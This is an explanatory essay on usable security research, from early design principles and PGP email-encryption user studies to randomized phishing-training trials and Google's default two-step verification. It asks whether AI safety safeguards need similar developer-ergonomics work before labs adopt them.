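# How usable security research made protections adoptable, and whether AI safety methods need the same work

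## What usable security studies, and why a working protection can go unused

Usable security is the study and design of protections that the people who rely on them can and do use correctly. It combines computer security with human-computer interaction and takes most of its methods from the latter. For example, researchers watch volunteers struggle with encryption software or interview employees about what they actually do with their passwords.

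The field of usable security exists because a protection can work as designed and still protect almost nobody. Email encryption is the usual example. Payne and Edwards (2008) observed in *A Brief Introduction to Usable Security* that nearly every major email program already included a form of it, and that most people thought securing their email was important. Most people still sent their email unencrypted. Encryption was available to them, but they had not adopted it, which would have meant switching it on and using it correctly in ordinary work.

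### Keys, certificates, phishing and second factors

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, in practice a very large number, can read it. In traditional schemes the same key scrambles and unscrambles the message, so two people must find a safe way to share it before they can write to each other. Public key encryption removes that step by using a linked pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. *Public key encryption*, a glossary entry from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), gives the example of a messaging app. When someone signs up, their phone keeps the private key hidden and sends out the public key, which anyone who has it can use to write to them securely. The name "public key" misleads beginners, so EFF suggests picturing it as a lock that the owner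 hands out freely. Encryption is end-to-end if only the sender's and recipient's devices can undo it, so that the company carrying the message cannot read it.

A public key that arrives over the internet might belong to the intended person or to an eavesdropper, and the key alone doesn't show which. Websites address this with certificates. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organization called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular site. When a customer opens a bank's page, the browser checks the bank's certificate before it sends anything private. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, depends on the site having a certificate.

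None of this protects a customer who has gone to the wrong site. Phishing means tricking people into giving credentials or access to an impostor. Typically, an email that looks like a notice from the bank links to a copy of the bank's sign-in page, where the customer types the password into the thief's form. The copy can have a valid certificate for its own, slightly different address.

Two-factor authentication limits the damage from a stolen password by requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in. For example, a bank might send a six-digit code to the customer's phone, so a thief who has only the password cannot get in.

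### Early forms of the idea

The demand for easy-to-use protections is older than computers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist and cryptographer, published six principles for military ciphers. The best known is that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Reuter, Lo Iacono and Benlian (2022), in *A quarter century of usable security and privacy research*, point to the much less familiar sixth principle, that a cipher must be easy to use because of the circumstances in which soldiers use it, and must not require mental strain or a long series of rules to remember.

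Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, brought the same idea to computing. Their tutorial lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms, offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Most are about engineering, such as keeping the mechanism small or giving each program only the privileges it needs. The eighth is "psychological acceptability". Designers should make the interface easy enough that "users routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". The mechanism should also match people's existing picture of what they want to protect, because someone who must translate that picture into a very different language will make mistakes.

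File permissions illustrate the second part. A manager thinks "my team can read this and nobody else can", but Windows XP gave her groups, permission types, and rules for combining them, and showed the result only behind an "Advanced" button. Robert Reeder and Roy Maxion built a replacement interface, Salmon, which kept the same underlying permissions but showed all the relevant information, including the resulting permissions, in one window. Payne and Edwards report that in the user study, accuracy rose fourfold and errors fell by 94 percent.

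Alt and von Zezschwitz (2019), in *Emerging Trends in Usable Security and Privacy*, date the field to the 1975 principle. That is too early, since very little research followed from it for two decades. Reuter and colleagues put the start in the mid-1990s, with work on passwords and email.

The most important password study was *Users Are Not The Enemy* (1999), in which Anne Adams and Angela Sasse investigated why people broke security rules. Security departments at the time tended to regard employees as careless. Adams and Sasse collected 139 answers to a web questionnaire, about half of them from one technology company, then held 30 interviews at that company and another in the construction sector. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. Half used linked passwords, some as simple as name1, name2, name3, to cope with having many passwords and having to change them.

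The employees blamed the rules. One said that he wrote his password down because he had to change it every month. Another said that constant changes drove people to choose passwords simple enough to crack within seconds. In both companies, the rules also conflicted with the way people worked. The technology company insisted on individual passwords for teamwork, but staff wanted shared ones. The construction company used group passwords even for personal information such as email, and staff there emphatically rejected them. People who found one password rule senseless sometimes concluded that all of them were, and got around those as well. Security departments took this as proof of carelessness and tightened the rules, which led to more of the same behaviour.

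This evidence is self-reported, from two companies and a questionnaire open to anyone, and people have a motive to blame the rule rather than themselves. The percentages should therefore not carry much weight. A contrast within the study is better evidence against the carelessness theory. Employees at the construction company, where security was poor and the threats were obvious, took exemplary care of their own passwords. Elsewhere, many errors came from ignorance that nobody had corrected. One interviewee, for example, thought his wife's maiden name was a safe choice because a stranger was unlikely to guess it.

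Official guidance has since moved much closer to this view. Singh restates two rules from NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the sign-in guidance from the US standards agency, in a public comment on the draft (2025). Services must not require a mix of character types, and they must not force periodic password changes unless there is evidence of a compromise. Meanwhile, people had more passwords to remember. By 2014, the average user had 27 accounts with passwords, according to Alt and von Zezschwitz.

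### A definition and a yardstick

Also in 1999, Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar gave the field its working definition, in a paper best known for an experiment in which most participants failed to sign and encrypt an email within 90 minutes. For Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, security software is usable if the people who are expected to use it:

1. reliably know which security tasks they need to perform;
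2. can work out how to perform them successfully;
3. do not make dangerous errors;
4. are comfortable enough with the interface to go on using it.

The second and fourth conditions could apply to any software. The first is specific to security, because protection is nearly always a secondary goal. Someone who wants to print a letter will search the menus until she succeeds, but when she sends it, she may never notice that she had to decide whether to encrypt it.

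The third condition is stricter than it looks because some security mistakes can't be undone. People learn a word processor by trying things and undoing them, but once a secret has been exposed, even for a minute, nobody can be sure that an attacker did not copy it. Whitten and Tygar call this the barn door property, after the proverb about locking the barn once the horse has gone. Software can also be comfortable to use and still fail this condition badly. Kazaa, a popular file-sharing program of the early 2000s, automatically shared its download folder, along with every subfolder of any folder the user selected. In a 2003 study by Nathan Good and Aaron Krekelberg, which Payne and Edwards describe, only 2 of 12 people could correctly tell which of their files they were sharing with the internet.

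Whitten and Tygar's minimal standard for PGP, the encryption program they examined, shows how much the four conditions require of someone using encrypted email. An ordinary person has to understand that encryption provides privacy and digital signatures prove authorship. She has to generate a key pair, publish the public key, and find the public keys of everyone she writes to. She must never trust the wrong key, lose the only copy of her private key, forget her pass phrase, or forget to encrypt. She should manage all of this within a few hours of reasonably motivated effort.

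The definition sorts software into usable and unusable. Comparing two protections takes a quantity, and a rough one is enough:

**protection delivered = share of people covered × share of them who use it correctly × share of attacks that correct use stops**

Two hypothetical tools show how much protection depends on coverage and correct use. The first stops every attack when used correctly, but it covers 2% of people, and only a third of those use it correctly. It delivers 0.02 × 0.33 × 1.00, or about 0.7%, of the possible protection. The second stops only 90% of attacks when used correctly, but it is on by default for 95% of people and requires so little of them that 99% use it correctly. It delivers 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 85%. The second tool therefore provides far more protection, although a cryptographer comparing the two designs on paper would pick the first.

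Because the factors multiply, a tool can't deliver more protection than its smallest factor allows. More work on the first tool's cryptography can't help, since that factor is already at 100%, but doubling the tool's coverage would double the protection it delivers. Perfect coverage would bring the second tool to 89% and perfect stopping power would bring it to 94%, so that tool would gain more from better security engineering.

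The formula holds only if its three factors are independent, and often they are not. Attackers look for unprotected people, so the formula can overestimate how many attacks a tool stops. If half of all attacks went to the 5% of people whom the second tool misses, it would stop about 45% of attacks instead of 85%. The formula can also underestimate a tool's effect. If the first tool's few users were journalists and dissidents who received 40% of the attacks, it would stop about 13%, which is poor but no longer negligible. (These figures are also invented.) Encrypted email works only when both correspondents have it, so with 2% coverage and no tendency for friends to adopt it together, only one pair in 2,500 could use it.

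The yardstick also leaves out the time a protection takes and the annoyance it causes. These still affect the result through the second factor, as they did with the monthly password changes.

### Three kinds of user

So far, "user" has mostly meant a member of the public, or an employee whose job has nothing to do with security. Two other groups also rely on protections that somebody else designed. Operators, often called system administrators, run systems, which includes installing updates, configuring servers and resetting accounts. Programmers write the software that everyone else uses. *Human Factors in Security Research* (Kaur, van Eeten and colleagues, 2021) classifies people by their task rather than by who they are, so a security professional who takes part in a study of an email program counts as an end user for that study.

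Experts need usable protections too. *Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources* (2020), a study of how administrators handle updates, cites research from 2001 in which administrators often struggled to understand the systems they managed. Programmers, like the public, often lack the motivation to focus on security. Alt and von Zezschwitz point out that developers concentrate on the feature they have to deliver and treat security as a secondary goal, and that a password login is easy to build while choosing the right encryption parameters is hard. Administrators' convenience also affects which protections the public gets. Alt and von Zezschwitz say one of the main reasons passwords persist is that they are so easy to reset.

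An expert's mistake also affects other people. A customer who ignores a warning puts one account at risk, but if the operator of a shop's website never installs a certificate, every visitor goes without encryption, however careful they are. In terms of the yardstick, the public's coverage often depends on correct use by an operator or programmer. Even so, far more research has studied end users than experts. Kaur and colleagues went through the proceedings of 14 conferences from 2008 to 2018 and found 557 papers that studied people directly, of which 509 dealt with end users and 48 with experts.

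Engineers at AI companies are operators and programmers in this sense. The protections they might adopt include safeguards, which are measures around an AI model that detect or block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. The question is whether AI safety methods need comparable work on developer ergonomics (how easily engineers can install, run, understand and maintain a tool in their existing work) before labs will adopt them, or whether something else is holding adoption back.

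## Find out where people fail: the studies of encrypted email

To repair a protection, researchers have to know where people go wrong with it, so they watch people use the software. Asking users is not enough, because they may remember only that an encryption program was confusing when they gave up on it, or may not know that they sent a secret unencrypted. Encrypted email is a good example of this research because several teams have run similar tests on different programs since 1999.

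### Walkthroughs and user tests

Whitten and Tygar evaluated PGP 5.0 with two methods. The first was a cognitive walkthrough, in which evaluators go through the software step by step as if they were beginners. At each screen they ask what a beginner would believe and note where that belief would lead to a mistake. A walkthrough can cover rare events, such as losing a key, that a short test with volunteers might never reach. Its weakness is that experts have to guess what beginners would think.

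The walkthrough of PGP found many errors that users would probably make. PGP illustrated encryption with pictures of keys and padlocks. An ordinary lock opens with the same key that closed it, so a beginner might wrongly expect to decrypt anything she had encrypted. One button both decrypted a message and verified its signature, but the picture on it showed only decryption, so users could take "verify" to mean checking that the decryption had worked. PGP prompted users to back up their keys somewhere other than the main hard drive, but the default location was its own folder. It also displayed the same mild question before deleting any key ("Do you really want to delete these items?"), although deleting the only copy of a private key makes everything encrypted to it permanently unreadable.

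The second method was a laboratory user test, in which researchers give volunteers a task and watch them attempt it. This shows real failures instead of predicted ones, but only on the tasks the researchers chose.

Choosing the task is harder for security software than for other software. In ordinary life nobody tells people when to encrypt, so if a researcher tells a volunteer to encrypt a message, the test can't show whether the software would have made her aware that she needed to. She also needs a secret that she considers worth protecting. The task should therefore be about something other than security, but require security to be done well.

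### Twelve volunteers and a campaign secret

In Whitten and Tygar's test, each participant played a volunteer campaign coordinator who had to email a political candidate's proposed itinerary to five team members. The researchers hoped that participants would want to keep the plans secret, because a volunteer would care whether the campaign succeeded. They recruited 12 experienced email users, aged 20 to 49, with at least some college education. A few worked with computers for a living, but none could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography.

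Participants had manuals, a short lesson on the email program, and 90 minutes. The five team members were dummy accounts that the experimenter operated from a laptop. If a participant sent the secret unencrypted, the "campaign manager" wrote back, explained what had happened, and asked for an encrypted test message. If a participant used the wrong key, a "team member" complained that he could not read the email. The experimenter revealed as little as was plausible in these replies, but participants who asked more questions still got more help. Whitten and Tygar accepted this unevenness because extra help could hide a problem with PGP but not create one.

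The instructions did ask for signed and encrypted email, which means that the test did not fully meet the researchers' own requirement. It measured how people fared once they knew they should encrypt, and it could not show how many would have thought of it. This is how far they got:

| Step | Participants who managed it |
|---|---|
| Work out how to encrypt with any key at all | 11 of 12 |
| Make their own public key available to the team | 10 of 12, three of them after an email prompt |
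| Get the team members' public keys | 8 of 12, five of them after some prompting |
| Send the team correctly encrypted email | 4 of 12 |
| Decrypt a reply | 4 of the 5 who received one |

The most common error was to encrypt with the wrong key. Of the 11 people who worked out how to encrypt, seven used only their own public keys, so the team could not read their messages. Two of them corrected the mistake after fairly explicit hints. One man never appeared to understand what was wrong, even after two complaints from the team. Another participant generated a new key pair for each of the five team members and encrypted the message with those, which is a reasonable guess for someone who knows that every recipient needs a key but does not know where keys come from.

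Three participants emailed the secret without encryption, all while trying to learn the program by exploring it. Two noticed immediately. The third seemed to believe that PGP had encrypted the message automatically, and he never found out how to encrypt.

The count of four successes overstates how well people did with PGP. Whitten and Tygar had given one team member an older type of key, and two of the four never sent him anything he could read. More importantly, hardly anyone checked whether the keys were genuine. Of the eight participants who downloaded the team's keys, three expressed some concern about trusting them, and none of those three used the labels that PGP provided for the purpose. Among the four who sent correctly encrypted email, only one gave a reason for trusting the keys, which was that the campaign manager had signed them all. The other three might well have encrypted the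 secret with an impostor's keys. Another participant worried so much about whether to trust the keys that she got stuck and made no progress in her last ten minutes, so the task as measured favored people who ignored the question.

### Five properties that defeat ordinary design

Whitten and Tygar argued that the design methods that work for other consumer software aren't enough for security, because security has five awkward properties. Most of these appeared in the test.

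1. **The unmotivated user.** Security is a secondary goal, so people put off learning about it, assume that it is working, or give up when it becomes annoying.
2. **Abstraction.** Managing security often means writing general rules about who may do what. Programmers do this all the time, but many other people find it alien. PGP, for example, rated every key for "validity" and "trust", and calculated the first from the second by a rule that users could discover only by reading the manual very carefully.
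3. **Lack of feedback.** The state of a security system is hard to summarize, and software can't check it for errors because only the user knows what she wanted. One participant spent 25 minutes sending test messages to find out whether she had encrypted them.
4. **The barn door.** Nobody can undo the exposure of a secret.
5. **The weakest link.** An attacker needs only one mistake. Users therefore have to attend to every part of their security, whereas someone can use a spreadsheet for years and ignore most of its features.

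The two researchers concluded that security must need design principles of its own, because PGP 5.0 failed despite having an interface that was attractive by ordinary standards. The test doesn't quite establish this. Many of the faults in the walkthrough are ordinary ones, such as key server functions that were hard to find, unexplained blue and brass key icons, and a status message that read "encoding" while the program was encrypting. A critic could reply that PGP 5.0 was not an example of good ordinary design. The five properties are still a useful checklist, whether or not they call for a separate set of principles.

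### Programs that encrypt by themselves

A later version, PGP 9, did more of the work for users. It created and distributed keys semi-automatically, encrypted outgoing email in the background when it could, and decrypted incoming email automatically. *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt*, a 2006 pilot study by Sheng, Broderick and colleagues, tested it with six beginners. All six could decrypt, and they generally had no trouble creating keys, but none of them managed to encrypt a message, sign one, or verify a key.

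Automation caused some of the trouble. While someone was writing an email, PGP 9 didn't show whether it would encrypt it. It confirmed encryption only after the message had gone, and gave no notice if the message went out unencrypted. Participants kept clicking the buttons for S/MIME, a rival encryption standard built into their email program, because they didn't realize that PGP was running in the background. Automatic decryption also made users vulnerable to fake messages. When Sheng and colleagues sent plain text that looked like a decrypted message, two of five participants could not identify the legitimate emails, even by comparing keys. All six people in the pilot failed at the main task. The sample is too small to give reliable percentages, but the result is enough to show that the step needs work.

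*Confused Johnny*, a 2013 study by Scott Ruoti and colleagues, seemed to confirm that hiding encryption was a mistake. It compared Private WebMail (Pwm), which worked inside Gmail and handled keys and encryption automatically, with MP, a separate desktop program that made users copy the encrypted text and paste it into an email themselves. People made fewer mistakes with MP, the clumsier program, and answered more questions about it correctly. Some Pwm users hesitated to trust software that gave so little sign of doing anything.

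The two programs differed in many other ways, however, so the scrambled text might not have been the reason. Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes*, tested this by building two versions of Pwm. In the automatic version, one click encrypted and sent the message. In the manual version, the first click encrypted the message and displayed the scrambled text, and a second click sent it. The researchers also fixed other suspected causes of the earlier confusion. They added short tutorials that appeared when people first needed them, and in the automatic version they relabelled Gmail's ordinary button "Send unencrypted". They also made Pwm pause for 1.5 seconds for each recipient and display a line such as "Encrypting for bob@gmail.com", because the earlier version had worked so fast that users doubted it had encrypted anything.

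The 51 participants, mostly undergraduates, played a new employee dealing with a company's paperwork and then someone sending credit card details to a spouse. This design came closer than the campaign scenario to making security a secondary goal. Early instructions required encryption, but in two of the six tasks nobody reminded participants to use it. Only one person forgot in either of those tasks. Overall, participants sent sensitive information unencrypted in 6 of 306 cases. They had practised encrypting within the previous hour, though, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would remember three weeks later.

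Ruoti's team measured usability with the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey that yields a score from 0 to 100. The manual version scored 81.1 and the automatic version 79.1. The average for both was 80.0, compared with 74.2 for Pwm in the earlier studies. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of encryption did equally well on usability, understanding and mistakes, but their data don't support all of that. Their sample was large enough to show that the usability scores were within ten points of each other. By their own calculation, they would have needed 774 participants to detect a 10% difference in understanding or mistakes. The safer conclusion is that automatic encryption need not confuse people as it did in 2013, if the interface makes clear what is happening.

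### Two beginners at once

In the 1999 test, a competent experimenter played the recipients and already had keys in place. When someone tries to start encrypting email with a friend, the friend has to set everything up too. Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, tested that situation with ten pairs of friends, all students. In the scenario, one friend in each pair needed help with a tax return and had to send the other an invented social security number. The researchers told the sender to encrypt the number with Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail services such as Gmail.

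Only one pair succeeded, and it took them 45 minutes. They were the only pair in which someone had learned about public key cryptography before. Seven pairs, including the successful one, at some point encrypted a message with the sender's own public key. Three pairs generated a key pair in the friend's name and tried to encrypt with that. Both errors had appeared in 1999 with a different program and interface. One participant eventually emailed his friend his private key and the password so that the friend could read his message.

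Testing both ends of the conversation also showed that recipients did not know what to do with an encrypted message, a problem the campaign scenario could not have revealed. In two pairs, the recipient did not realize that they had to install Mailvelope to read the message. One participant thought the block of characters was an image that had been garbled in transit.

Mailvelope's mean usability score was 34.5 out of 100, below the 15th percentile of systems rated on the scale. Even that is probably too high, because recipients who never received an encrypted message did not have to rate the program, and only six of the ten recipients did. The senders, who had to start the process, gave it 30.5. One student said that outside the laboratory, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." Yet 242 users on the Chrome Web Store had given Mailvelope an average of 4.6 stars out of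 5, presumably because most people who gave up on it never left a review.

### Interface or architecture?

Whitten and Tygar blamed the interface for failures like these, but Simson Garfinkel, then a doctoral student at MIT, blamed the underlying system, particularly key certification, the process of establishing who owns a public key. In his view, PGP requires people to do something that no interface can make easy.

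Garfinkel (2005), in *Design Principles and Patterns for Computer Systems*, illustrates this with Bob, who wants to send his friend Alice a private email. He searches the websites of two well-known certificate authorities for her certificate and finds nothing, because the university laboratory where she has her account issued it. A better search page on either site would not help, because Bob has no way to know which directory to search. A single worldwide directory is also unlikely to solve the problem, since countries would not accept a single authority to run it.

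Garfinkel proposed that users should not have to find or certify keys. In his approach, which he calls key continuity management, software creates keys automatically and remembers the first key it sees from each correspondent. If a later message arrives with a different key, the software can alert the user. However, an impostor who makes contact first will look like the real correspondent. Garfinkel and Robert Miller tested the idea on 43 people in a study called *Johnny 2*, using colours to show whether a message's key matched the one on record.

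Whitten continued to work on the interface. By 2004 she agreed that key certification was extremely confusing, but she thought that software could teach it. Her prototype, Lime, kept certification out of the main window until people needed to trade keys, then explained it in six help screens. Garfinkel, who was on the other side of the dispute, reports that 45% of participants using Lime succeeded at certifying keys, compared with 0% and 10% in Whitten's comparison groups. This is the best evidence that presentation matters, but it also shows the limits of presentation, since more than half of the participants still failed with an interface designed specifically to teach this task.

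The Mailvelope results support Garfinkel's view. After sixteen years of new software, people still had the same two misunderstandings about keys, and the only pair to get past them included someone who already knew the theory. The Pwm results also support it. Pwm's users never had to handle a key, and in a test the same year, with participants from a similar student population, it scored 80.0 to Mailvelope's 34.5. But Pwm also had built-in tutorials, which nearly all the Mailvelope participants wished for, and these may explain some of the difference. A fair test would keep the interface the same and change only how the software handles keys.

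Changing a tool's architecture can make it usable by somewhat changing the protection it provides, as happened with Pwm. In their Mailvelope paper, Ruoti and colleagues class the 2013 version of Pwm as a form of key escrow, in which a third party holds users' keys, and say that such systems are less secure than traditional PGP.

Other results support Whitten and Tygar. PGP 9 automated much of the key management, but all six beginners still failed to encrypt, largely because they could not see what the program was doing. The first version of Pwm confused people for a similar reason, and better labels and tutorials seem to have fixed most of the confusion. Users also had trouble with Garfinkel's own approach. According to Ruoti and colleagues, a study by Garfinkel found that encryption was integrated a little too seamlessly into Outlook Express, and that some users did not read the instructions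 that came with its visual indicators.

On this evidence, each side is partly right: getting the right key and using it correctly is mostly an architectural problem, while knowing whether a message is protected is mostly an interface problem. The two positions are also closer than they look. Whitten and Tygar wanted to hide the validity and trust ratings from beginners because most people want protection from eavesdroppers and aren't worried about false keys. They presented this as interface design, but it was also a decision to leave beginners without the protection against false keys that PGP was built to provide.

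### A diagnosis that someone can act on

To make email encryption easier to use, developers need to know which step people fail at, how many people fail at it, and whether to change the wording, the workflow or the architecture. Knowing only that it is too hard doesn't tell them what to change.

Some failures can be fixed by changing the wording. If people can't tell which button sends a message unprotected, a label such as "Send unencrypted" may be enough. Other failures require changing the order or timing of the steps. All ten Mailvelope senders were confused about what their friend had to do before receiving encrypted email. The researchers suggested that when a sender has no key for someone, the program should automatically email that person a request to install the software, create a key pair and reply with the public key. The keys would work as before, but neither friend would have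 to figure out the sequence.

In 1999, seven of 11 people mistakenly encrypted with their own public key instead of the recipient's, and seven of ten pairs did the same in 2015. Because the error persisted at roughly the same rate despite a large change of interface, redesigning the icons again probably won't fix it. The software could instead find the recipient's key and apply it without asking, as messaging apps now do, although users then have to trust whoever supplies the keys.

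Frequency alone is a poor guide to which failure to fix first, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Someone who encrypts a message with their own key wastes time but exposes nothing, because nobody else can read the result. Only one participant in the Mailvelope study emailed his private key and its password, but in real life anyone who intercepted that email could have read every message encrypted to him, past or future.

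## Decide whether to train people or change the default

Once researchers know which mistake people make, designers can teach people to avoid it or change the system so the mistake does less harm. Phishing is a good test of this choice because organizations have tried both on a large scale. Employers send their staff fake phishing emails to teach them to recognize real ones. Google instead changed the default by turning on a second sign-in step for more than 150 million people, so a thief who had phished a password would still need something else to sign in.

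### Trials of phishing training

Most workplace phishing training follows a method called embedded training. The employer emails its own staff a simulated attack, and anyone who falls for it lands on a page explaining the mistake, on the theory that people learn best right after an error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an early version called PhishGuru. Kumaraguru, Sheng and colleagues tested it on employees of a Portuguese company in *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training* (2008). According to slides from the CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory (2009), these employees did significantly better two days after the training than on the day of the training, and no worse after a week. The team's next study, *School of Phish* (2009), had 515 participants and found that people retained what they had learned after 28 days.

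A much longer trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), had the opposite result. Over 15 months, a company of more than 56,000 people sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Half of them saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as submitting a password, and the other half saw no training. The trained half clicked on 3,593 emails, about 6.1% of those they received, while the untrained half clicked on 3,087, about 5.2%. The trained half also took more dangerous actions, 2,730 compared with 2,155.

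The training page appeared only after a failure, so it could affect only what people did next. This makes the number of people who clicked on two or more emails especially relevant. It was 801 with training and 647 without. Lain and colleagues note that they tested one way of delivering training, a page that nobody had to read. One explanation they suggest is that the page gave employees a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them.

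*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar experiment at UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system. Its 19,789 employees received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. One randomly chosen group saw only an error page when they clicked. Four other groups saw training, either as a static page or an interactive exercise, and either general or specific to the email they had just fallen for.

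The training helped, but not much. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The content of the email mattered far more, as four of the ten lures show:

| Subject of the email | Untrained group who clicked | Trained groups who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
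| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital also required a yearly online security course that covered this kind of deception at length. Employees who had finished it within the past month were about as likely to click as those who had not taken it for over a year.

Results from recent studies without random assignment are mixed. Tóth (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 organizations for 12 months and reports that continuous training halved successful compromises within six months. But this is a trend over time, and at the hospital the failure rate varied from 2% to 31% with the choice of lure alone. We would want to know how untrained people did with the same emails before crediting training with the drop.

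*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 employees of a research university. Of those who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who did not. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for them, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked also saw a training page, so the study cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of clicking.

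### Why the results differ

One reason is that most employees barely look at the training. Volunteers in laboratory studies often spend several minutes on it, and in one study they spent 15 minutes. At the hospital, over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Ho and colleagues found no sign that people had grown tired of the training, since the completion rate was 23% the first time and 24% after that.

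It is less clear whether making people finish the training would help. Employees who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had started one but not finished. Conscientious people may be more likely to finish and less likely to click. Ho's team think this doesn't fully explain the difference, because people who completed a static page did no better than those who closed it. But finishing the interactive version meant answering every question, which may have selected more strongly for conscientious people.

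The measured benefit also depends on when researchers test for it. Ho's team cite studies in which security quiz scores returned to their earlier level within four or five months, and one in which the gain disappeared after a month. A 28-day test can therefore find a benefit that has mostly gone by the end of a 15-month trial.

Whether training seems to work can also depend on what researchers measure and which lures they use. At the university, clicking on one email and seeing the page made people more likely to click on the next, but also slightly more likely to report it, by about 0.8 percentage points. Researchers who measured only reporting would have called the same program a success. If they tested the hospital's training with only the login email, they would conclude that it cut failures by two-thirds, but with only the vacation email they would conclude that it did nothing.

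The randomized workplace trials deserve the most weight because they compare trained and untrained people who received the same emails. Besides the two large ones, Ho and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Caputo and colleagues that found no significant difference over three rounds. In a smaller follow-up by Lain's team, training produced small gains, but emails warning of consequences for failing the next test did at least as well. None of these trials found a large benefit from training.

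### The best case for training

An attacker often needs only one employee to click, so a small improvement from training may do little to protect an organization with thousands of employees. Suppose a phishing email reaches 50 people, each of whom has a 10% chance of clicking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, that figure falls only to 98.7%.

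The same arithmetic is a reason to teach people to report suspicious email, since one report can alert the whole company. University employees reported 5.6% of the simulated emails. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 50 recipients reports an attack is about 94%. Lain's partner company added a reporting button to its email program, and employees used it to catch hundreds of real phishing campaigns that the company had not seen before. Reports of the simulated emails came in fast enough for the company to detect a new campaign within minutes.

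This is the strongest argument for training, though it supports the button more than the simulated attacks. The company had simply advertised the button in its internal news. Hydari and colleagues found that training pages promoting reporting could largely eliminate the increase in later clicking. But each page went with a different email, so the emails might explain some of the difference.

Some defenders of training say the problem is its current form. Shaila Rana, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, told IEEE Transmitter (2025) that effective phishing education has to be immersive and engaging. The trials of web-page training can't rule that out. But immersive training would presumably take more of employees' time, so it would have to produce a larger benefit to be worthwhile.

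Employers may have to train people whatever the trials show. Organizations run training programs partly to satisfy regulators and insurers, and the US health department recommends monthly simulations for medium and large healthcare organizations. A hospital has good reason to comply, but these outside pressures aren't evidence that training works.

Ho's team also describe embedded training as a multibillion-dollar industry. The hospital's contract with its supplier, Proofpoint, prevented the team from publishing examples of the supplier's emails and training pages. In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (2025), two members of the team, Dameff and Mirian, asked whether vendors should collect, share and analyse the results. The concern is reasonable, because a vendor that chooses the lures and has no untrained group for comparison can make training look effective by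 later sending emails that are easier to spot.

### Google turns on the second step

Google offered two-factor authentication for years before making it a default, and few people used it. *Two-factor Authentication* (2015) put adoption at no more than 6.4% of users, based on more than 100,000 Google accounts. In January 2018, Google engineer Grzegorz Milka said the figure was still below 10% of active accounts, according to CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication*. Google had not made it a default because it feared the inconvenience would drive people away, a reason Milka summed up as "usability" in Gizmodo's *How Google Fights Password Thieves*.

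As a compromise, Google asked for extra proof only when a sign-in looked suspicious, for example because it came from a new device or an unusual location (Google, 2017). This gave people some of the protection without an extra step every time, and it limited the risk of locking them out.

In October 2021, Mardini and Kim (2021) announced in *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* that Google would automatically enrol another 150 million people in two-step verification by the end of the year and require two million YouTube creators to turn it on. Google chose accounts that already had a suitable backup, which *Google to auto-enroll 150 million user accounts into 2FA*, by HKCERT, describes as either a Google app that could confirm a sign-in or a backup mobile device for recovering the account. In February 2022, Kim (2022) reported in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had enrolled more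 than 150 million people and that compromises had fallen by 50% "among those users".

The increase in coverage is impressive, but the 50% figure needs more caution. Google didn't explain how it calculated the figure, and Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* noted that the company didn't disclose how many accounts had been compromised. Kim's wording suggests a comparison with the same users before enrolment, but 9to5Google reported a comparison with people who were not enrolled. If 9to5Google is right, part of the difference may have existed before enrolment, because people with a backup phone may look after their accounts better in other ways.

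Even if the true effect were half as large, it would be bigger than the effect of the hospital's training, which cut the odds of clicking by about 10%. The outcomes differ (hijacked accounts versus clicks), but there is good reason to expect the default to do better, because it still works after someone has fallen for the email and given away the password. Thieves can sometimes phish the second proof as well, so later designs replace it with something that people cannot give to the wrong site.

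### Is it rational to ignore security advice?

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research has an economic explanation for why people reject protections that experts recommend. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that they are often right to. Everyone who follows a piece of advice pays for it in time, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Advice is worth following on average only if

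**cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm**

Herley applies this to the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He estimates that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year and supposes that each victim spends 10 hours sorting out the problem. The average loss is then 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or 2.22 minutes per user per year. If checking addresses takes a minute a day, each user spends 365 minutes a year on it. Following the advice therefore takes 164 times as much of users' time as phishing does, even if it prevents every attack.

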